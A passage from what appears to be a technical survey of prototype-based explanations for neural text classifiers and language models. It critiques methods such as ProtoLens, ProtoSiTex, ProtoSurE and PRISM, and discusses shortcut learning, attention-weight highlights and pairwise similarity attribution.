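Their other experiment closely resembles the form header. They chose 100 of the 200 species at random and saved all the training images of those species as heavily compressed JPEGs, which leaves traces that people barely notice. They then tested the networks on images with the same pattern of compression and on the original images.

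| Encoder | Accuracy, compressed as in training | Accuracy, original images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 35.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 36.0 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 31.5 |

These accuracies cover all 200 species, but for 100 of them the images were the same in both tests. The entire drop therefore comes from the 100 species with compressed training images, whose accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points. The networks had learned to use the traces of compression. Yet the explanations matched heads with heads and wings with wings, and users could not see from them that compression mattered. When the original image replaced the compressed one, the similarity scores dropped sharply and other prototypes often scored highest.

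Compressing a random half of the images of every species during training mostly solved the problem, with accuracy between 74% and 78% on both kinds of image. Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a call for caution, and don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general.

The problem in the JPEG experiment can also occur with text, because it requires only a feature that correlates with the label in the training data and that the display doesn't single out. Headers, signatures, text length and leftover formatting can all be such features. A reader can in principle see most of them, unlike the nearly invisible traces of compression.

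The experiment with altered pixels is harder to repeat with text. Words can't be changed by 3% the way pixels can, and a network that compares whole texts doesn't match separate parts, such as a bird's head or stomach, that could be confused. The closest equivalent would be to search for synonyms that leave the label alone but change the nearest prototype, for example from a review about food to one about parking. The attack programs that Sourati and colleagues used could be adapted for this, since they already search for small edits that change the label. The success rates for birds don't indicate what such a search would find.

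Nobody appears to have published either experiment for a text prototype network. The recent critiques examine the head, as Koulogeorge and colleagues do for text, or use images, as Baniecki and Biecek do.

### Evidence from text encoders

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show how easily people find meaning in lists of similar texts. They used BERT without fine-tuning to compute embeddings for about 625,000 sentences from four sources. They picked individual numbers in the embedding, which they call neurons, and for each one listed the ten sentences from one source with the highest values. They made similar lists for random directions in the embedding space, and lists of ten random sentences for comparison. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each list.

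Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the random lists. The random directions had no learned role, but their top sentences looked just as meaningful. The patterns depended on where the sentences came from. For one neuron, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, while those from Wikipedia described dated events such as a battle or a stadium plan.

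Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT grouping similar sentences together, so that the sentences at the far end of almost any direction have something in common. A prototype is also a vector, and under cosine similarity its best matches are the texts whose embeddings point most nearly in its direction. A randomly placed prototype would therefore probably have coherent-looking neighbours too. The study tested directions in a frozen encoder rather than trained prototypes, but it suggests an easy control. Designers of prototype layers could mix lists of the best matches for trained prototypes with lists for random vectors and ask people to tell them apart.

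GAProtoNet's second attention head responded to prototypes about service when the model was given a review of a crowded diner, although the review never mentions service. One of the three service prototypes is a complaint about "poor service" and a forgotten part of the meal, which fits badly with Wen and colleagues' suggestion that the model inferred good service.

The complaint begins by praising big, beautiful plates, and the diner review praises "overflowing plates" and huge portions. The encoder may have responded to the plates, to general approval, or to something no reader would notice. The attention score is a single number and is consistent with all three. To distinguish them, one could add sentences about friendly service, rude service, and parking to the diner review, one at a time, and see which change the second head's scores. These edits would test the encoder, using GAProtoNet's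 explanation only to measure the result.

### What the neighbours can show

The displayed texts still have some value because they show which reviews the encoder places close together, even if the reason is unknown.

Nearest neighbours can help find errors in the training data. In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on 1,666 examples, 10% of them deliberately mislabelled, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They flagged a training example when it was the nearest neighbour of a new text and its label differed from BERT's prediction for that text. Of the flagged examples, 84% were mislabelled, and these made up 73% of all the wrong labels. Checking examples in order of their training loss would have meant going through about 65% of the data to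 find as many wrong labels.

Nearest neighbours can also reveal odd groupings. One text described a man in a white and orange shirt who "jumped into the air", and BERT wrongly classified the statement that his feet were off the ground as a contradiction. The four nearest training examples all mentioned colours and were labelled as contradictions. This suggested that BERT had linked colours with contradiction, and a test using LIME's word scores supported the idea.

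*An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) likewise found that similar training texts can expose misleading patterns in the data. The students in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' study probably did much worse because one planted adjective in a long film review is easier to miss than colours in four pairs of short sentences. Neighbours seem most useful when the texts are short and the shared feature is easy to spot.

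The evidence does not establish that the neighbours caused the decision. Rajani and colleagues removed the 10% of training examples that appeared most often as neighbours and retrained BERT. Performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed random examples. This shows that such examples matter for the classifier as a whole, but not that a particular prediction depends on its own neighbours. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) tested this dependence more directly by removing a test image's k nearest neighbours and retraining. Predictions changed somewhat, but removing more neighbours did not have a consistently larger effect.

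Whether a partial explanation is enough depends on its use. Someone cleaning a dataset needs a list of suspicious examples and can check each by hand, so a missing reason matters little. A moderator who wants to know how colleagues handled similar posts can read the displayed ones and judge whether they are similar enough. A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know which part of the text counted against them, and the nearest prototype may not show this.

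### Neighbours without a prototype layer

Rajani and colleagues got all their evidence from an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, without adding a layer or changing any weights. They stored the classification token's normalised vector for each training text and looked up the nearest ones for each new text. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that sentence embeddings allow similar analyses after training, but present having this capability built in as proto-lm's advantage.

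The base model's neighbours are at least as useful as prototypes for learning about the encoder. They come from the entire training set, so they can be much more specific than the best of 20 prototypes. They also describe the classifier the developer already uses, whereas adding and training a prototype layer produces a different one. Storing the embeddings for ProtoTEx's roughly 14,900 training sentences, with 1,024 numbers each, would take only about 60 megabytes.

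The prototype layer still has two advantages. The classifier uses the layer's similarities to make its decision, whereas the base model's linear layer never compares a text with its neighbours. The prototype layer also provides a fixed set of cases that users can edit and auditors can read before the classifier processes any new text.

Simpler methods can approximate both advantages. Rajani and colleagues let the neighbours vote on texts for which the model had low confidence, so the neighbours contributed to those decisions. This raised BERT's accuracy from 47.2% to 48.5% on a set of deliberately difficult examples and RoBERTa's from 44.4% to 47.9%. Accuracy on the other datasets changed less or not at all. To get a fixed list of cases, a developer could cluster the stored embeddings with k-means and read the text nearest to each centre.

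To measure how much the layer adds for users, researchers could plant a form header in the training data and train a base model and a prototype version with the same encoder. They could then ask people to find the header using the prototypes, the base model's nearest neighbours, or the k-means examples. If people didn't find it more often with the prototypes, there would be little reason to add the layer for this purpose.

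## Attempts to carry the explanation down to words and into the model

When a prototype is a whole text, the user sees only two long texts and one similarity score, and may not notice that a form header caused the match. Several designs compare smaller pieces of text so the user can see which words matched. Another approach keeps the single score and divides it among the words. Two recent models use prototypes for different purposes, one to imitate a large language model from outside and the other to break down its next-token predictions.

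### A word's vector contains more than the word

A designer can compare prototypes with individual token vectors instead of the pooled vector. But self-attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector, so a match with the vector for "lamp" is not necessarily a match with the word.

Suppose token vectors have two numbers. The first is 1 for the word "lamp" and 0 for other words. The second is 5 for every token in a message with the form header and 0 for every token in a message without it, because self-attention has spread this information through the text. A prototype at the vector for "lamp" in a complaint with the header is then (1, 5). Its squared distances to two new tokens are:

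- to "parcel" in a message with the header, (0, 5): 1
- to "lamp" in a message without the header, (1, 0): 25

The word "parcel" is much closer to this prototype than "lamp" is. A user who saw "parcel" matched with "lamp" would probably conclude that the network groups complaints about goods, and would still not suspect the header.

Cutting the text before the encoder reads it prevents this. The vector for "the lamp arrived broken" then depends only on those four words. But the encoder no longer sees the context, so the words get the same vector even when they come from "I never said that the lamp arrived broken".

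| Design | Unit compared with prototypes | What the encoder reads to compute its vector |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level Proto-Trex, Friedrich and colleagues | Group of four tokens | The whole text |
| ProtoLens, Wei and Zhu | Span of consecutive words | The span |
| *ProtoSiTex* | Part of a sentence | That part |
| *Learning to Explain* | Sentence | The sentence |

### Groups of words in Proto-Trex

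Comparing each word-level prototype in Proto-Trex with every possible group of tokens would take too much computation, since a text of 40 tokens contains 91,390 groups of four. Friedrich and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the number of groups.

A sliding window groups neighbouring tokens. A four-token window that moves one token at a time yields 37 groups from a 40-token text. The window can also skip tokens to reach more distant ones, but the main results come from windows without gaps.

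The alternative is to add a self-attention layer between the encoder and the prototypes. This layer selects the tokens that receive the most attention, twice as many as a prototype contains, and leaves their vectors unchanged. If each prototype has four tokens, the layer selects eight, which can form 70 different groups of four. A group can combine words from opposite ends of a review.

The window was more accurate than the attention layer on Yelp with all three encoders: 95.32% against 94.16% with GPT-2, 92.10% against 89.66% with BERT, and 92.71% against 91.09% with DistilBERT. Its explanations were also more readable, because neighbouring words usually form a phrase, while the attention layer tended to pick punctuation and stop words such as "the" and "of". Friedrich and colleagues cite earlier research that found the vectors of these tokens to be among the most dependent on context.

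That finding undermines the word-level explanation. Commas and stop words express little sentiment on their own, so if groups rich in them still support an accuracy of 94.16%, much of the sentiment has probably reached those tokens from the rest of the review. This is especially likely in GPT-2, where each token draws only on earlier ones, so only the last token, often a full stop, has access to the whole text.

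The window produces better phrases but uses the same kind of vectors. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that these vectors should already contain information from the whole text, which "cannot be visualized easily". A developer could measure how much the surrounding text affects a match by keeping the matched phrase, such as "great service", replacing the rest of the review with complaints, and recomputing the similarity. A large drop would mean that the displayed words did not account for the match.

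### Attention weights as highlights

Proto-lm compares whole texts, but its pooling weights also serve to highlight words in the input.

Researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights can often produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this does not rule out attention as one plausible explanation among several. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) cites both papers for the view that attention weights alone cannot serve as explanations.

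The problem applies to proto-lm because self-attention mixes the token vectors before pooling. A weight measures how much of a token's vector enters the embedding, but not which words the vector's content came from. Suppose self-attention has made the vectors of "delicious" and the full stop identical, and their weights are 0.79 and 0.11. Swapping the weights would leave the embedding, every similarity and the decision unchanged, but the highlight would move from the word to the full stop. Real token vectors are rarely identical, but the more they share, the less can be learned about the words from the weights.

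### ProtoLens: cutting first, encoding afterwards

Wei and Zhu's ProtoLens looks for a separate span of the text for each prototype. For one prototype, the steps are:

1. Divide the text into short runs of n words, called n-grams.
2. Encode each n-gram by itself.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each n-gram and the prototype, which gives a list with one number per n-gram.
4. Feed this list to a small neural network, which returns several bell curves along the text, each with a centre, a width and a weight.
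5. Take the curve with the largest weight, and cut out the span from one width before its centre to one width after it.
6. Encode the span by itself and compute its cosine similarity to the prototype.

The model normalises the similarities and combines them into a decision with a logistic regression. If the strongest curve is centred on the twelfth n-gram and has a width of 2, the span runs from the tenth n-gram to the fourteenth. The span's length can therefore differ between prototypes and between texts.

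According to these equations, the encoder never receives the whole text, so once a span is chosen, its similarity depends only on the words inside it. This improves on word-level Proto-Trex. If a complaint classifier of this kind relied on the line "Customer Care Form 7", the vector for "parcel" could not carry that information. Some prototype would have to match a span containing the line, and the user would see it.

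The rest of the text can still influence the choice of span, because the small network in step 4 receives the similarities of all the n-grams. It is unclear how that network learns to place its curves. The printed loss appears to evaluate the curves at similarity values, which are at most 1, although the curves are centred on positions, which can be in the hundreds. Training with the loss as printed would pull the spans towards the start of the text, so the program probably uses a different one.

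Wei and Zhu varied the n-gram size on three datasets and got the best accuracy with five words. They attribute the lower accuracy of shorter n-grams to missing context and suggest that longer ones add noise. Missing context also affects the final comparison, since the last three words of "I was hoping for a highly entertaining flick" would look like praise on their own.

One film review that the network correctly classified as negative produced these matches:

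| Span | Similarity | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "problems with this film: 1 cheap special effects" | 0.657 | −0.956 | −0.63 |
| "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" | 0.676 | −0.809 | −0.55 |
| "there was no character development" | 0.664 | −0.756 | −0.50 |

The first and third spans are clearly complaints. The second could come from a delighted viewer, yet it has the highest similarity of the three to a prototype about frustration. Because the encoder processed the span alone, the high similarity must come from those eight words. The cause may be "ended up", which can suggest reluctance, or the mention of length. ProtoLens narrows the search from a whole review to a phrase, but it doesn't show how the encoder processes that phrase.

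To align the prototypes with real sentences, Wei and Zhu first cluster the training sentences with k-means and keep the 50 nearest to each centre as candidates. The exact rule for moving a prototype p towards c, the average of its three nearest candidates, is:

p′ = ω(p + τu) + (1 − ω)c, where ω = sigmoid(γ(d − τ))

Here d is the distance from p to c, u is the direction from p to c, τ is the step size, and γ controls how sharply the rule switches from taking one step to moving all the way to c. Removing a term that rewards differences between prototypes lowered accuracy by between 1.1 and 3.1 percentage points on five datasets.

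Wei and Zhu also classified hotel reviews with prototypes from other datasets. Accuracy was 96.3% with hotel prototypes, 95.4% with Yelp prototypes and 94.3% with Amazon prototypes. They conclude that the prototypes capture patterns that generalise. The result also resembles, in a milder form, the test in which car prototypes identified birds. It doesn't discredit the explanations, since it is reasonable to compare praise for a hotel with praise for a restaurant, but it does suggest that accuracy depends little on which prototypes are used.

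### ProtoSiTex: separate encoding, joint classification

Like ProtoLens, *ProtoSiTex* divides the text first. It splits sentences at commas, semicolons and other punctuation, so "The view was breathtaking, but the staff was rude" becomes two parts. The encoder computes one vector for each part, and the model assigns the part to the prototype with the highest cosine similarity. The user sees the training phrases nearest to that prototype and a summary of them by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

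The program calculates the labels differently. An attention mechanism compares each prototype with every part of the text and computes a weighted mixture of the parts. A feed-forward network turns each prototype's mixture into one score per label. To score a sentence, the program looks up the prototype assigned to each part, adds the label scores of those prototypes, and caps the total at 1. It adds the sentence scores in the same way to score the whole text.

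The text therefore gets mixed again after encoding. The part about rude staff may be assigned to a prototype about staff, but that prototype's label scores depend on a mixture that can include the part about the view. The displayed phrases explain the assignment, but the scores also depend on attention and a multilayer network, so the researchers call the design "semi-interpretable".

Adding up capped scores can also produce certainty from weak evidence. The average hotel review in the dataset has nine sentences. If each sentence had three parts and each part contributed 0.04 to the label "food", every sentence would score 0.12 and the review would reach 1.08, which the cap reduces to 1. Training discourages such totals when the label is wrong, but readers cannot detect them from the individual matches.

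The paper's error analysis includes a related case, in which the model mislabeled a film review even though its parts matched suitable prototypes and those prototypes had suitable classes. The researchers blame the aggregation, which can give too much weight to strong local cues. They argue that the prototypes still helped to locate the error. That is fair, but it also means that a user can find every displayed match convincing and still be misled about the decision.

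Another error comes from the rule for splitting text into parts. The phrase "Spacious room with balcony with amazing view of the valley and the falls" should have received labels for the room and the location, but got only the room label. Because it contains no comma, the phrase forms a single part, and each part can have only one prototype. A tweet reading "i love ur angry comments" was classified as anger, apparently because of the word "angry". The encoder had enough context but still produced a vector that led to the wrong emotion, and the prototypes cannot explain why.

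### Dividing a similarity among pairs of words

A developer can also try to identify which words account for a similarity score without changing the classifier. Ordinary attribution methods attribute a prediction to the features of one input, but a similarity score depends on two texts, so it is natural to attribute the score to pairs of words, one from each text.

If an embedding were the sum of separate word vectors, with e(a) = u₁ + u₂ + … for one text and e(b) = v₁ + v₂ + … for the other, the dot product e(a)·e(b) would be the sum of uᵢ·vⱼ over all pairs. Each product would be the contribution of one pair of words. Transformers are not additive in this way, so Möller and colleagues approximate the encoder's behaviour along a path.

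They start from a reference text made of padding tokens and move in small steps to the actual input. At each step they compute the Jacobian, a table of how strongly every number in the embedding reacts to every number in the input. Averaging over the path gives an integrated Jacobian J with a useful property:

J(a − r) = e(a) − e(r)

where r is the reference. If e(r) is zero, the similarity is therefore exactly

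e(a)·e(b) = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ = (a − r)ᵢ (JₐᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ (b − r)ⱼ

Adding up the entries for each pair of tokens gives a table with one row per token of the first text and one column per token of the second.

A one-dimensional encoder shows why it matters to average the derivative along the path from the reference to each input. Let e(x) = x², with the reference at 0 and inputs of 2 and 3. The similarity is 4 × 9 = 36. The derivative is 2x, which averages 2 on the path to the first input and 3 on the path to the second. The attribution is therefore 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36, equal to the similarity. Using only the derivatives at the inputs, 4 and 6, would give 2 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 144.

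An exact explanation requires shifting all embeddings so that the reference lies at zero and replacing cosine similarity with the dot product. Both changes require fine-tuning. On a sentence similarity benchmark, the best adjusted model's rank correlation with human ratings was 85.9 out of 100, compared with 87.6 for the best ordinary model. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a later approximate version works on unmodified models and correlates sufficiently with the exact one.

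In a published example with a similarity of 0.82, the table links "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other and matches "coffee" with "coffee". These attributions are to the ninth layer, whose vectors already include information from the surrounding words. The method needs the least computation at that layer. For one model, 50 steps were enough at layer nine and 1,000 at layer seven, but the errors for earlier layers had not begun to converge after 2,500. Another model, based on RoBERTa, reached an average error of 0.01 at the input within 2,500 steps. A developer who wants attributions to words rather than to contextualised vectors has to run the full calculation down to the input.

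The tables are also hard to shorten. The 5% of word pairs with the largest attributions added up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points because many attributions are negative and cancel others. Bringing the deviation below 5 points requires at least 78% of all pairs. Showing only the three strongest pairs would often explain the score poorly.

Another family of methods starts from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output value back through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer. BiLRP does this for every number in both embeddings and combines the results into scores for pairs of input features. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced BiLRP and tested it on a neural network trained to copy a hand-written similarity program exactly. BiLRP came closer to the program's known explanation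 than three simple baselines. The test assumes that two models with the same outputs have the same explanation, an assumption that a defender of prototype layers had to reject. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) adds propagation rules designed for transformers.

These methods suit projected prototypes well because each is the embedding of a real text, so the comparison is between two texts. For the complaint about a late parcel, the table could show that most of the similarity comes from pairing the two texts' headers. A prototype with only a label has no words of its own, so the developer could divide its similarity only among the words of the input.

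Möller and colleagues tested pairs of sentences rather than prototypes, and it is unclear whether anyone has applied such a method to a prototype network. The amount of detail would be a practical problem, since a network with ten prototypes of 15 tokens each would produce 1,800 contributions for a 12-token message. Even a complete table of these would be limited, because attributions can show which pairs are relevant "but not why", as Möller and colleagues put it.

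### A prototype model that imitates a language model

*Learning to Explain* describes ProtoSurE, which, unlike the classifiers above, is a surrogate model. It is trained to reproduce the decisions of a large language model so that its explanations can be used in place of those the large model lacks.

ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences, encodes each one, and compares it with every prototype by cosine similarity. A linear layer turns the similarities into class scores for each sentence, and the sum of these scores determines the decision. To train it, the researchers prompted four language models, with three to eight billion parameters, to classify reviews, encyclopedia articles and consumer complaints. They collected 2,000 answers for each model and dataset and used these as training targets instead of the true labels.

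In the paper's illustration, a hotel review gets 0.87 towards "positive" for a spotless room and 0.70 for helpful staff. It gets another 0.45 for "The breakfast buffet offered only a few cold pastries, but the coffee was excellent", which matches a prototype about breakfast. That sentence contains a complaint and a compliment, but the explanation cannot separate them because its smallest unit is a sentence.

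ProtoSurE also uses information from inside the language model. A post hoc method estimates how much each token influenced the language model's answer, and these scores adjust the attention within ProtoSurE. The scores raised agreement with the language models by only 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, so a developer without access to a model's internals would lose little by leaving them out. The formulas suggest that the gain is small because a sentence's scores add up to 1 before they enter the attention calculation, and a second softmax flattens the resulting token weights. In a sentence of 20 tokens, even a token that received all the attention would get a weight of only e / (e + 19), or about 0.13, compared with 0.05 for plain averaging.

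ProtoSurE gave the same answer as the language model on 89.6% of texts on average. Agreement ranged from 70.2% for the smallest model on encyclopedia articles to 98.7% for Mistral-7B on hotel reviews. With only 128 training examples, agreement was between 80% and 85% in most cases.

High agreement is easy to reach when both models are usually right. If each labels 97% of hotel reviews correctly, they agree on at least 94%, even if the surrogate was trained on the true labels rather than the language model's answers. The encyclopedia articles fall into four categories that are easy to tell apart, and Wei and Zhu's bag-of-words classifier got 99.3% of them right. Yet ProtoSurE disagreed with Llama-3.1-8B on 9% of the articles and with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on about 30%. Many of these disagreements are probably errors by the language model that ProtoSurE did not reproduce. Users most need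 an explanation for such errors, so the most useful figure would be agreement on the texts that the language model gets wrong, but the paper does not report it.

The researchers also compared ProtoSurE with four post hoc methods on six measures of faithfulness, most of which involve removing or adding sentences and checking how the prediction changes. ProtoSurE had the best average rank, 1.55, ahead of integrated gradients with 2.46. Removing the sentence it ranked as most important reversed 18.7% of decisions, compared with 15.8% for integrated gradients. The definitions of the measures refer only to "the model", so it is unclear whether the language model or ProtoSurE made these decisions. If ProtoSurE made them, the measures do not test whether it explains another model.

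Even on the favourable reading, ProtoSurE shows only which sentences matter and what kind of sentence goes with which answer, not how the language model arrives at the answer. It is the kind of post hoc explanation that Rudin criticises, and it adds another opaque encoder between the user and the model. According to the paper, its explanations are only as faithful as the surrogate's approximation of the language model. When the surrogate and the language model disagree, ProtoSurE explains a decision that the language model did not make.

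### Prototypes in next-token prediction

*Prototype Language Models* puts the prototypes inside the language model itself. Its architecture, PRISM, keeps the usual stack of transformer layers, which produces a vector z at each position in the text. An ordinary model multiplies z by a matrix W to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. PRISM first compares z with thousands of prototypes by cosine similarity, discards negative values, and keeps the k highest, usually between 16 and 256. It then writes z as a weighted sum of the active prototypes plus a residual r, which is whatever the sum fails to capture:

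z = a₁p₁ + … + aₖpₖ + r

Multiplying by W divides the token scores in the same way:

Wz = a₁Wp₁ + … + aₖWpₖ + Wr

The term Wpⱼ is a fixed list of the tokens that prototype j favours. In a model trained on children's stories, given the prompt "it can be fixed with a little", a prototype for idioms mainly supported "bit", one for practical help supported "help" and "work", and another supported "love" and "care".

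The left side of the second equation is the ordinary output layer. Since r is defined as the remainder, the equation holds for any set of prototypes, including random ones. Suppose z = (3, 4) and the output weights for a token are (2, 1), so its score is 10. A single prototype at (5, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to z and accounts for (3, 0), which contributes 6 to the score, and r contributes the other 4. A prototype at (0, 5) would instead contribute 4 and r would contribute 6, but the model would predict the same token.

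The prototypes therefore explain a prediction only to the extent that the residual is small and the prototypes stand for recognisable groups of training text. Additional loss terms, including versions of R₁ and R₂, train the model towards both. In a model with 124 million parameters, deleting the prototype part raised the cross-entropy from 1.25 to more than 9, which ruins the model. Deleting the residual raised it by only 0.64, but this still cut the geometric average probability of the correct token by nearly half, so an explanation that omits the residual leaves out a good deal.

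The clustering terms made the prototypes much more recognisable. They raised the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest training position from 0.18 to 0.99, while increasing the cross-entropy only from 1.244 to 1.251. For a story about a birthday cake, the strongest prototype changed from one that favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" to one that favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter".

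At larger scale, the loss in performance varied with the training data. The table compares models with 1.6 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better. The last column gives the average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training text | Model | Tokens | Perplexity | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Ordinary | 10 billion | 15.24 | 48.89 |
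| FineWeb-Edu | PRISM | 10 billion | 15.96 | 48.95 |
| Nemotron-CC | Ordinary | 10 billion | 15.50 | 49.67 |
| Nemotron-CC | PRISM | 10 billion | 17.90 | 47.32 |
| Nemotron-CC | PRISM | 50 billion | 15.26 | 49.75 |

On the second corpus, PRISM needed about five times as much text to match the ordinary model. The prototypes do not change the output formula, so this difference must come from training, where the additional terms constrain the vectors that the transformer layers produce.

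Those constraints affect the model's internal representations to some extent. When the researchers added prototypes to a finished model and continued training parts of its output stage, the similarity between prototypes and training positions rose no higher than 0.47. When they trained everything together from scratch, positions with similar vectors also tended to activate the same prototypes, even two layers before the output. Most of the text classifiers in this field start from a pretrained encoder, so they resemble the first case, where the effect was weaker, although fine-tuning the whole encoder might reduce the difference.

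Developers can also adjust PRISM's prototypes. The researchers used a keyword filter to find 86 of 16,384 prototypes that favoured sexual vocabulary and suppressed them during generation. On a scale from 0 to 2, another language model's average rating for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15, while its rating of text quality stayed at about 1.0. The setting subtracts five times each prototype's contribution, which lowers the scores of the favoured words more than removing the prototype would. Comparing this method with lowering the same keywords' scores directly would show how much the prototypes add.

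PRISM can thus show which groups of training contexts support a token and by how much, but not why the transformer layers activated those groups. The researchers acknowledge that the prototypes expose only the final step of the computation, and propose placing more prototypes inside the transformer layers. One could then look for the earlier prototypes that activated the idiom prototype. The links between prototypes would still need to be explained, and the researchers suggest estimating them with Jacobians or by replacing internal values and observing the effect. A text encoder could in principle use the same construction, with prototypes at several depths instead of one set after the last layer.
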